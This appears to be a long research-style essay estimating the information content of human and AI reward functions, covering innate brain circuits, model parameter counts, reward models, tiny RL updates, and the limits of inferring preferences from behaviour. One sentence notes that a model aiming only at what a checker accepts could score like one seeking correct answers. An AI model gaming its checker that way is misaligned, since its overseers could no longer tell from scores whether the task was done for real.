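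The genome could supply only a small share of the information. Choosing a training signal from 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, choosing a source region from 100 takes about 7, and three further settings at 8 bits each take 24. That is 41 bits per assessor, or about 5 kB for a thousand assessors, plus one shared learning rule. These numbers are illustrative, but none of them depends on how complicated spiders or scientists are, because the information about them comes from the world. A single innate detector the size of Shuvaev and colleagues' digit network would take up more space than all thousand assessors.

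### Evidence for each part

The innate detectors have the best support. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved drawings in front of babies who were minutes old. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple face than one with scrambled features. In later experiments, newborns also looked longer at patterns with more detail in the upper half, even when these didn't look like faces. This suggests a very crude detector, as one would expect if the genome's description of it is short. But following a pattern or looking at it longer doesn't prove that newborns find it rewarding.

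The location of these detectors is also uncertain. Byrnes usually places the visual ones in the superior colliculus, but thinks some or all of the detection may happen in the neighbouring parabigeminal nucleus. He also has doubts about the methods in some of the papers. A detector's exact location matters less to the number of bits in the reward function than whether the detector is innate.

A computer model shows how a cue this simple could teach something more complicated. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave a program a crude innate detector for "mover" events, in which one thing causes another to move. In a baby's surroundings the mover is often a hand, so the program could use these events as labelled examples to learn to recognise hands. It also had a crude innate face detector, which it used to find the eyes. Given the assumption that people tend to look towards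 their hands, it could then learn to tell which way someone is looking. The model doesn't show that babies learn this the same way.

There is some evidence that flies have separate training signals. Asterisk reports that the fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of its internal state and, to some extent, outside cues. Each kind sends signals to a different part of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations. This resembles a small set of assessors, each with its own training signal, much more closely than it resembles a single reward number sent to the whole brain. But 20 is far fewer than hundreds or thousands, and a fly's wiring can't show that a human amygdala works the same way.

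An experiment on rats comes closer to the evidence Byrnes needs. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats to avoid a lever whose appearance signalled an unpleasant squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted any salt while short of it. If they had learned only that the lever was bad, they should have kept away. Byrnes explains the result with an assessor that predicts the taste of salt and an innate rule that makes salt attractive to an animal that needs it. The experiment supports the idea that rats predict the taste of salt separately from whether it is good or bad, but it doesn't show which neurons make the prediction or how they learned to.

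The least certain part is the full loop, in which an assessor's guess changes the reward that then drives learning. Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative", and says it is hard to name the exact next experiment or to turn the idea into a project for a graduate student.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has applied the mechanism to social life, where the gap between innate circuits and learned concepts is widest. He is very confident about innate detectors and assessors but much less confident about the particular social circuits. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint of the same work, still presents his answer as a sketch.

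In his account, crude detectors for faces, voices, touch and other signs of people switch on a single signal that roughly means "thinking of a person". An assessor learns to predict this signal, so the thought of an absent friend can also switch the signal on.

The observer's brain then needs to estimate how the other person feels. It has assessors that learn from the observer's own experience which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure or distress. Byrnes proposes that when the "person" signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second, and the cortex's model of feelings settles on whatever fits the person in view. If Zoe is in view and looks upset, the distress assessor responds, although it learned from the observer's distress. It also has to stop learning during that moment. Otherwise, because Zoe's distress doesn't predict the observer's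 own, it would gradually learn not to respond to hers.

Two further quantities determine the reward. One is a scale from friend to enemy, which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and an enemy's unpleasant. The other is arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A boss and a neighbour may both count as friends, but the boss's mood usually has more effect. In pseudocode:

```
person = face_seen or voice_heard or person_guess > P
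if person: ignore_own_body()
if person: reward = reward + A*arousal*friend*feeling_guess
```

Here `feeling_guess` is positive for pleasure and negative for distress, and `friend` is negative for an enemy. The three lines are about 140 characters long, or 1,120 bits, but they leave out the detectors, the assessors and the rules that decide who is a friend. Byrnes suspects there are many such rules. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons for friend and enemy.

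The rule doesn't mention approval, but Byrnes thinks it produces a desire for approval anyway. Eye contact activates the circuit especially strongly, and so does someone walking up and saying hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. What you mostly learn to want, then, is for people to be pleased while they think about you. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four types:

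| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval: you want them to like you | Sympathy: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer |

Marblestone's shame fits the approval box. LeCun seems important, so arousal is high, and Marblestone imagines LeCun annoyed at what he has just heard. The assessors respond to this imagined scene, and the reward is negative. Everything Marblestone knows about scientists and podcasts is learned. The genome supplied a face detector, some assessors and a multiplication.

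One circuit could produce both sympathy and a desire for approval, even though the two don't always go together. Byrnes thinks their relative strength depends on what most often activates the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to people across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would learn to want approval more than to feel sympathy. He therefore expects people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to care more about status relative to compassion than other people do, but he hasn't checked this.

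The animal evidence is limited. Rats will free a trapped rat, but in one experiment they did so only when they were friendly towards it. Byrnes admits that a simpler rule could explain this, such as one that rewards a rat for hearing happy squeaks. He found no evidence for or against the idea that rats make an effort to harm rats they dislike.

Compassion may not need a dedicated circuit. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* presents it as a by-product of learning. If the brain learns to predict its own rewards from its concepts, the prediction for "pain" may carry over to other people's pain. If that is right, compassion adds almost nothing to what the genome must specify. Byrnes objects that the brain would unlearn this mistaken prediction, just as it would learn to ignore spiders that were out of sight.

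The description could also be longer than Byrnes's sketch suggests. He says evolution could easily have used two, three or seven circuits where he proposes one. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that a desire for approval can sustain punishment once people admire those who punish rule-breakers, but doesn't explain why anyone started punishing. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at those who make their own lives worse, as when someone misses out on pizza because their sister voted for sushi. In his account, everyone then learns that anger shows what a person values, and people begin to punish others in order to impress. Punishment needs no extra rule if this explanation works, but at least one if it doesn't.

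### When the assessor is wrong

An assessor can learn the wrong thing because it relies on whatever happens to predict its signal. Suppose someone has only ever seen spiders in the cellar. "Spider" and "cellar" are then always active together when the person flinches, and under the learning rule above both weights approach 0.5. An empty cellar will then produce an output of 0.5.

If the steering subsystem overrides this guess with a 0, the cellar's weight drops to 0.4, and repeated visits bring it close to zero. In defer-to-predictor mode, the steering subsystem uses the guess as the right answer, so the error, s − o, is zero and the assessor learns nothing. The cellar stays frightening until an override corrects the guess, which may never happen if the person avoids the cellar.

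If AlphaZero's network overrates a position, the result of the game corrects it, because the network does not influence the rule that scores the result. In Byrnes's model, the mistaken guess becomes part of the reward. The person's value function may then predict that reward perfectly, and they will avoid the cellar for what looks like a good reason.

Sympathy can go wrong in similar ways. People can feel it for a teddy bear, and they can fail to feel it for a person whose face they aren't looking at or whom they have learned to see as an enemy. Sympathy also gives people a motive to look away from a suffering friend, because looking away stops the unpleasant feeling. Indifference to strangers may have helped our ancestors have more children, so whether a failure to sympathise counts as an error depends on whether the standard is reproductive success or something else.

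Some assessors might also get worse with age. A comment under *Intro to brain like AGI safety 13* speculates casually that a goose's assessor for "mother" could drift after the imprinting period and start responding to noise. The genome might then need another rule to switch it off.

On this theory, two people with identical genomes can have different reward functions, because their assessors learned from different experiences. The innate part is the rule that trains the assessors, and it may be short. An exact description of one adult's reward function would also need the learned weights. With a thousand assessors, 10,000 inputs each and 8 bits per weight, these would take 80 million bits, more than Yudkowsky's figure for all the instructions that wire the brain. The weights would be useless without that person's cortex, because we would need it to tell which input stands for spiders and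 which for Yann LeCun.

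## Comparison with the parameter counts of trained models

One adult's thought assessors could hold 80 million bits of learned weights, even if the innate rule that trains them is short. AI models show the same imbalance between learned weights and training rule on a much larger scale. The largest models can hold tens of thousands of times as much information as the 7.5 MB that Yudkowsky allows for wiring the human brain, but we can infer very little from this about the size of the human reward function, because the machine's information is learned and the human's is inherited.

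### From parameters to bits

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is one of the largest language models of known size, with 1.05 trillion parameters according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Mistral put the parameters online for anyone to download in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon's Ergo, announced that December, is slightly larger at 1.1 trillion, according to Shivam's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026).

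OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the parameter counts of their flagship models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score higher than Ergo on Amazon's own software engineering test, but outsiders don't know whether they are also bigger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) proposes a way to estimate parameter counts from how many facts a model can reproduce.

The simplest way to convert a parameter count to bits is to use the model's file size. At 16 bits each, Mistral Large 4's parameters take up 2.1 terabytes (TB), or 280,000 times 7.5 MB. But the file size depends on how finely the developer rounds the parameters. Ergo comes in three versions, of 2.22 TB, 1.17 TB and 626 GB, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The smallest uses about 4.5 bits per parameter. If it works nearly as well as the largest, most of the bits in the largest add very little to its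 performance.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can actually store. They trained small transformers on random strings. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount stored is

stored = H(x) − H(x|θ)

where H(x) is the information in the dataset x, and H(x|θ) is the length of the same dataset after compression with the help of the trained model θ. As the dataset grew, the stored amount rose and then levelled off. Dividing this maximum by the number of parameters gave about 3.6 bits each. Models that used 32 bits per parameter stored only 9 per cent more than models that used 16.

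At 3.6 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 could hold about 470 GB, or 63,000 times 7.5 MB. This is a huge extrapolation, because Mistral Large 4 has about 150,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table of measurements, which had 6.9 million. The small models also used all their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), whereas Mistral Large 4 uses only 49 billion.

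Other experiments gave lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on made-up facts and got about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a test with random labels, based on the one by Morris and colleagues, that gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers.

| Bits per parameter | Basis | Size of Mistral Large 4 | Multiple of 7.5 MB |
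|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | File size | 2.1 TB | 280,000 |
| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues | 470 GB | 63,000 |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li | 260 GB | 35,000 |
| 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 105 GB | 14,000 |

### What the genome corresponds to

A model's weights contain what it learned from its training data. They correspond to the strengths of the roughly 100 trillion synapses in a person's brain. Even at one bit each, these strengths would take 12.5 TB to store, far more than Mistral Large 4 takes on any row of the table.

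The genome is more like the code that engineers write before training starts, which sets out the network's architecture, the learning algorithm and the measure of success. In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky argued that nothing like today's training methods would produce anything resembling "an evolved human with 7.5MB of brain-wiring information and a childhood". One reader objected that Alexander hadn't suggested that training should discover the 7.5 MB. In the reader's view, programmers would write it themselves, since most of it would be the kind of thing they already code, such as learning rules, network layouts and reward calculations.

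Ergo shows how small such code can be compared with its result. Amazon describes Ergo's pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, as "bitwise deterministic". Running the same program on the same data should therefore produce exactly the same weights. This gives an upper bound on their conditional complexity:

K(weights|data) ≤ length of the training program, with its settings and random seed

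The program that trains a model presumably takes megabytes at most, while the trained weights take terabytes. The program produces those weights only through training, much as a genome produces an adult brain only through a childhood. The parallel isn't exact, because growing a brain involves a lot of chance, and even identical twins end up with different synapses.

The genome is far too small to hold anything like trained weights, which counts against the common comparison of evolution to pretraining. Its size fits better with Patel's suggestion that much of what evolution found was reward functions. Marblestone suspects that rewards make up more of the human "code" than of AI code. AI engineers like simple objectives, such as predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have built many objectives for different parts of the brain and switched them on at different ages.

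### The genome anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more careful comparison between genomes and parameters in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She made several estimates of the computation needed to train such an AI, each based on a biological quantity. For one of them, the genome anchor, she assumed the model would have as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. She gave this estimate a weight of 10 per cent.

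The idea was that evolution adjusts a genome much as training adjusts a model's parameters, and that the number of things to adjust affects how many trials the search needs. Each trial would be slow, because evaluating a genome can take a lifetime. On this view, the 750 million parameters contain the instructions for a learner, which then has to acquire an adult's knowledge.

The reasoning is sound for a machine that engineers develop through an outer search over designs, with a lifetime of learning inside each trial. OpenAI's evolved loss function for simulated ants is a small example. Engineers instead build language models by writing the learning rules by hand and using training to fill in the knowledge, which takes far more parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 1,400 times the anchor's number of parameters. This doesn't refute the anchor, since nobody has tried to reach such capabilities with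 the kind of search it describes.

The rate of one parameter per byte is also arbitrary. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the whole genome would take 1.7 billion parameters to store, and the 8.2 per cent that Rands and colleagues consider functional would take about 140 million. The anchor does not help estimate the size of the reward function, because it counts the entire genome.

### Like with like

It is fairer to compare learned content with learned content and code with code. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a useful lower figure for the size of training code. It trains a small language model in about 600 lines of Python, or 24 kB at 40 characters a line. It is this short because it relies on large software libraries, just as DNA relies on the cell. Companies' training code is much longer, partly because it has to coordinate thousands of chips.

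| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learned content | Synapses: 12.5 TB at 1 bit each | Weights of Mistral Large 4: 470 GB at 3.6 bits each |
| Instructions for building the learner | The genome's brain wiring: perhaps 7.5 MB | Training code: 24 kB for a teaching program, much more in industry |
| What counts as good | Innate reward function: 40 to 120 kB, from guesses of one to three thousand lines | A checking rule: tens of bytes, plus the answers |
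| | | A written constitution: about 140 kB |
| | | A learned reward model: several GB |

The human reward function no longer looks especially small. The sizes given for its AI counterparts range from a few dozen bytes to billions of bytes, mostly because the amount of prior knowledge assumed differs.

Checking rules are common in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. One such rule, "1 if answer == correct else 0", has 29 characters, but someone also has to supply the correct answers. At about 10 bits per answer, a list of answers to 7,500 problems takes about 9 kB, over 300 times the size of the rule.

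Helpfulness and honesty are much harder to check automatically. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written a document about how it wants them to behave. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) gives its length as 84 pages. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the version Anthropic published in January 2026 at over 35,000 tokens. At about four characters a token, that is 140 kB, or slightly more than three thousand lines of code. A good language model can compress English to roughly one bit per character, which would reduce the text to about 18 kB.

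Something has to read the document and judge whether an answer fits it, so a computer couldn't run the document itself as a reward function. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model does this by comparing pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices become training data. Anthropic explains in *Claude's Constitution* that it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts, having learned from human text. The document can therefore use a word like "honest" without including a program that detects honesty. Anthropic also concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the text.

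This specification can also end up in a model's weights. Willison recalls that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to output a long document about its values that wasn't in its prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing all 140 kB word for word would take only about 300,000 parameters.

### Why reward models are so large

A reward model is a neural network that reads an answer and gives it a score. Engineers usually make one by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and training it on people's choices between answers. The standard formula for the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

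P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

where r is the model's score. If a scores one point more than b, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers a. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2022, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, or 12 GB at 16 bits each. The reward model was trained on people's rankings of between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. There are about 7 million ways to rank nine answers if ties are allowed, so one ranking contains at most 23 bits. All the rankings together contained at most 95 kB of information about which answers people preferred, less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of the reward model.

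Most of a reward model's remaining parameters are used to understand the answers it scores. Suppose someone asks whether it's safe to take two medicines together. The rule "prefer the answer that is true and won't hurt anyone" is short, but applying it takes a knowledge of English and pharmacology, and some idea of what a worried patient might do next. A reward model contains this knowledge as well as the preference, much as the robot's friend-detector contained knowledge of faces and haircuts. In terms of conditional complexity, K(R) is large because R includes much of the world model W, while K(R|W) may be small.

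The 95 kB limit applies to what the reward model could learn from the rankings, and people's preferences could be more complicated than that. If they are, the model either misses the complications or fills them in from what it learned about people in earlier training. The rankings also reflect the tastes of the few dozen people who made them, and those people often disagreed.

An AI's reward specification could be shorter than the one in the human genome even if both rewarded the same things, because engineers train reward models after pretraining, when the network already has concepts of medicine and harm. Innate circuits have to work before a baby has any such concepts, so they need their own detectors and assessors.

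### Redirecting a model with 26 bytes

If a preference takes little information to describe given a world model, a small change to a pretrained model should be enough to make it pursue something different. Researchers have tested how small such a change can be, though mostly for teaching skills rather than preferences.

In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained a network with 199,210 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, but let training adjust only 750 numbers, which determined the changes to all the parameters through a fixed random formula. The network still reached 90 per cent of its normal performance. They called the smallest count of adjustable numbers that achieves this the intrinsic dimension of the task. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta applied the same method to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Adjusting 200 numbers was enough for it to reach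 90 per cent of its full performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same. That threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because always giving the more common answer is right about two thirds of the time.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got by with even fewer. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 7.6 billion parameters, and trained it on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. The reward was a checking rule that accepted only exact matches with the right answer. They changed each table of weights M in the network to

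M′ = M + A(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)B

Here A and B come from M, and the P's are fixed tables of random numbers. Training adjusts only the v's, and many of the network's tables share the same v's. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model to imitate worked solutions.

| Numbers trained | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
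| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning needs so few because the reward separates what matters from what doesn't. A worked solution contains a lot of information about wording, and a model trained to imitate it isn't shown which parts led to the right answer. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit. The model tried each of the 7,500 problems four times in each of three rounds, so it received at most 90,000 bits of reward, or about 11 kB.

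The model probably already knew the mathematics, as the researchers suggest, and the 26 bytes only had to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance.

Part of the gain may also come from how the test was set up. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained Qwen model scores 88.2 per cent on the same problems, a figure taken from earlier work, and training 13 numbers raises this only to 91.8. Harder problems provide better evidence. Across six sets of problems, including GSM8K, the average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent when training could adjust 13 numbers, and to 55.2 when it could adjust all 7.6 billion. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

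The experiment doesn't show that human values could also fit into a few hundred bits once a model knows enough about the world. Its problems have one right answer each, and the researchers don't claim that the result extends beyond mathematics. Nobody has a similar list of correct answers for how to weigh honesty against kindness. A pretrained model may well have concepts of both, since people often write about them, but a small update can only use distinctions that the model already makes.

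The 13 numbers are a change to the model's policy, so they aren't a reward function either, and they have no meaning without this particular Qwen model and the random tables. The reward was the checking rule and its list of answers. A model that tries to get the right answer and one that tries to write whatever the checker accepts could get the same score, and nobody could then tell them apart from the scores alone.

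## Inferring the reward function from behaviour

Watching people raises the same problem as scoring a language model, because very different aims can lead to the same behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to 1964, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who sees the best way of controlling a system can work out the objective it optimises. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when a government changes its policy, so a rule fitted to past behaviour can fail just when the government relies on it. Someone who knew people's aims could still work out how they would respond to the new policy.

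In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote one of the first machine learning papers on inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. They therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but it may not be the reward function the agent has.

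Many later methods assume that the agent usually takes the better option but sometimes doesn't. In the maximum-entropy form, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the probability that an agent takes a particular path is

P(path) = e^(R(path)/λ) / Z

R(path) is the total reward along the path, λ sets how random the agent is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If actions have partly random outcomes, the formula also multiplies by the chance of each outcome. With λ = 1, a path with 1 more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and a path with 5 more is about 148 times as likely.

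To fit the formula to drivers, for example, an algorithm starts with a guess at how rewarding each type of road is and calculates how many miles of motorway an average trip should include. If real drivers use more motorway than that, it raises the reward for motorways and recalculates. Occasional mistakes help the observer, because an agent that takes the best option four times out of five shows roughly how much better that option is, as well as which one is best. If the agent always took the best option, the observer would learn only which one it was.

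### One cat, two reward functions

Suppose a cat moves between a kitchen and a garden through a flap. At each step it can stay where it is or go through the flap, and wherever it starts, it ends the step in the kitchen 80 per cent of the time. The observer knows that λ is 1 and that the cat discounts future reward by half per step. Both of these reward functions fit:

| What the cat does | Reward A | Reward B |
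|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Goes out | 0 | −2 |
| Stays in the garden | 0 | 2 |
| Comes in | 1.39 | 5.39 |

Reward A gives the cat 1.39 for ending a step in the kitchen. This is the natural logarithm of 4, which produces the observed odds of four to one. Reward B adds 4 for starting a step in the garden and subtracts 2 for ending one there. Under B, a cat that goes out loses 2 immediately and gains 4 on the next step, which is worth 2 after discounting. The two changes cancel, so the cat goes out exactly as often as under A.

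The difference matters if the owner has to lock the flap and wants to leave the cat where it will get more reward. Under A, the cat gets 1.39 a step in the kitchen and 0 in the garden, so the owner should leave it in the kitchen. Under B, it gets 1.39 in the kitchen and 2 in the garden, so the garden is better. The owner can't find out which is right by watching the cat use the unlocked flap, however long they watch.

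B differs from A by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that, for an agent of this noisy kind in a fixed environment, every reward function that produces the observed policy π has the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, E averages over the possible next states s′, and v can give each state any score. Whatever scores we choose are the agent's value function. The policy and the value function together would determine the reward, but the policy alone gives no information about the value function.

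Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward function contains nk numbers. We can determine only n(k − 1) of them from the policy, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. For the cat, that is two out of four. If we set v to zero everywhere, the reward becomes λ log π(a|s), and the cat appears to have no interest in the future. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be explained this way, however far-sighted it seems.

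In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible given various other kinds of data. Exactly optimal behaviour rules out far fewer of them than noisy behaviour does. Skalse and Alessandro Abate also showed that the standard methods can infer the wrong reward if the observer is mistaken about the agent's discount rate or how its environment works.

### A second cat

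The observer can distinguish A from B by also watching a more patient cat with the same reward function, one that discounts by only a tenth per step. Under A, this cat too ends 80 per cent of its steps in the kitchen. Under B, going out gives it a reward of −2, then 4 a step later, which is discounted to 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The garden is worth 1.6 to this cat and the kitchen 1.39, so it ends 55 per cent of its steps in the garden.

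Cao and colleagues prove that two such agents are generally enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. The agents must differ sufficiently in their discount rates or in how their environments respond to their actions; a difference only in how the environments look isn't enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the data cannot identify the original reward if shaping it one way for the first environment and another way for the second can give the same result. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies agents that share a reward function but differ in discount rate or environment.

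Perfectly rational agents require more environments. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who watches such an agent in enough suitably chosen environments can identify its reward for each state up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. For the noisy cats, the observer can also identify the scale, but only because they know λ. Doubling both λ and every reward would leave the behaviour unchanged.

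A deadline can take the place of a second environment. On the last step, only the immediate reward matters, so a cat in the kitchen with reward B would stay there 97 per cent of the time instead of 80. A deadline identifies the whole reward function only if that function stays the same over time, the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied paths, and the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps. The last condition fails if, for instance, the states strictly alternate between day and night. Adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time one then doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The observer also has to watch many runs up to the deadline, whereas one long run is enough when there is no deadline.

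The theorem applies to people only if they all share exactly the same reward function. They live in many environments and vary in patience, which could help, but hunger, age and learned thought assessors all change what a person finds rewarding. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows how people turn rewards into actions, and this assumption is the most problematic.

### When the planner is unknown

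A man at an office party refused cake at three and finished the leftovers at five. He may have cared about his health and given in to temptation, or he may have wanted cake all along and been too embarrassed to take it in front of his colleagues. To choose between these explanations, we need to know which of his actions was a mistake.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong write a person's policy π as p(R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, which includes all the person's biases and lapses. Their first theorem shows that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and follow the policy regardless. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function. More data doesn't help, because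 the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

A machine with this kind of ignorance can serve the person it is supposed to help poorly. Its regret is the reward it could have obtained for them minus the reward it did obtain. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the machine follows, for some possible reward function its regret is at least half the largest possible.

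The usual response to too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Their main result is that this doesn't work either, because several absurd explanations are very short:

| Planner | Reward function | The man, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rational, with lapses | Health, keeping promises, some cake | He gave in at five |
| Does what he does, whatever the reward | Always zero | He wants nothing |
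| Takes whichever action pays most now | 1 for doing what he does, otherwise 0 | He wanted every single thing he did |
| Takes whichever action pays least now | −1 for doing what he does, otherwise 0 | He always does what he wants least |
| The first planner, reversed | The first reward function, reversed | He wants to be ill and is bad at it |

All five pairs produce identical behaviour. A program for the second, third or fourth needs only the shortest code that computes the man's policy, plus a line or two, so these pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. The fifth uses a reversed planner, −p, which treats any reward function as if it had the opposite sign, so −p(−R) = p(R). It is only two minus signs longer than the first pair, but a machine that maximised its reward function, −R, would try to make the man ill.

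Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the shortest one. The sensible pair has to contain detailed information about which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered more for goods if the digits were high, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to classify this as a bias, say how strong it is for each product, and still allow that paying more for better chocolate is reasonable. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier answers. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* summarises the claim: a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour. A commenter there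 doubted this, since behaviour also contains a lot of information unrelated to preferences.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the same argument would show that simplicity is useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. They could instead combine empty initial conditions with a law that lists everything that ever happens. If a short program can generate this list, that account is nearly as short as the real one.

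He also argues that the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy. A program for any of the absurd pairs has to compute the man's policy, and the shortest way to do that might be to run the true planner on the true reward function. Each absurd pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a little extra, so a search from shortest to longest would find the sensible pair first. The sensible pair's complexity is no objection, because the policy is complicated too.

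Armstrong replied that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to a list of someone's biases, which is evidence that the sensible pair contains information the policy doesn't. He is less worried about the absurd pairs in the table, which two bits of extra information would exclude, than about the other pairs, almost as absurd, that would take their place. Excluding all of those would amount to writing in the right answer by hand.

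The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because in physics any account that correctly predicts events is good enough for most purposes. A machine meant to help the man has to work out whether to hide the leftovers, as well as predict that he'll eat them. Kokotajlo answers that physicists also need to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which they can't learn from a law that merely lists events.

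Another participant suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising now". Armstrong agrees that such remarks are useful, but speaking is also behaviour, and the observer needs some assumption about when people are sincere and when they are right about themselves.

Kokotajlo has shown that the second half of the argument is unproven, but the double negative is harder to answer. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, it is only a few bits shorter than the double negative. Kolmogorov expected description lengths to differ by hundreds of bits between reasonable programming languages, so a language that describes costs more briefly than rewards could make the double negative shorter. Kokotajlo still suspects that simplicity isn't enough, partly because the shortest account of a person may not divide into a planner and a reward function.

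### What a limit on length would add

The estimates from genomes and circuits don't depend on behaviour, so they could exclude some pairs that behaviour can't. Suppose we knew that the innate reward function takes at most 320,000 bits, the figure for a thousand lines of code. The reward "1 for doing what he does" has to contain the man's whole policy. Even if we already knew everything that has happened to him, specifying that policy would probably require specifying the design of his learning system, which may well take more than 320,000 bits by itself. If it does, we could rule out both this reward function and its negative.

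| False account | Does the limit exclude it? | Would knowing the planner exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | No | Yes |
| Reward for doing what he does | Probably | Yes |
| The negative of that reward | Probably | Yes |
| Double negative | No | Yes |

We don't need a theorem to exclude the zero reward, because anyone who has tasted sugar knows that some things are rewarding. But no limit on length can exclude the double negative while keeping R, because R and −R have almost exactly the same length. About 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ other reward functions also fall within the limit, and each has some planner that would produce the man's behaviour.

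Knowing the planner would help much more. It would rule out all four false accounts, since each uses the wrong planner. The man's case would then resemble the cat's, where much less uncertainty remains. Neuroscience might eventually identify the planner. Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed Armstrong would say it would help only if it came with a function that reads off the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

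Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* compares an algorithm whose every step we can follow with one that also has labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector" on its parts. The labels don't follow from the steps. Someone could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" and keep the same diagram, or shrink both to thin wires and call everything else the action selector. Further assumptions reduce the options, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. One commenter objected that preferences might not be part of the algorithm, but something that onlookers calculate from it.

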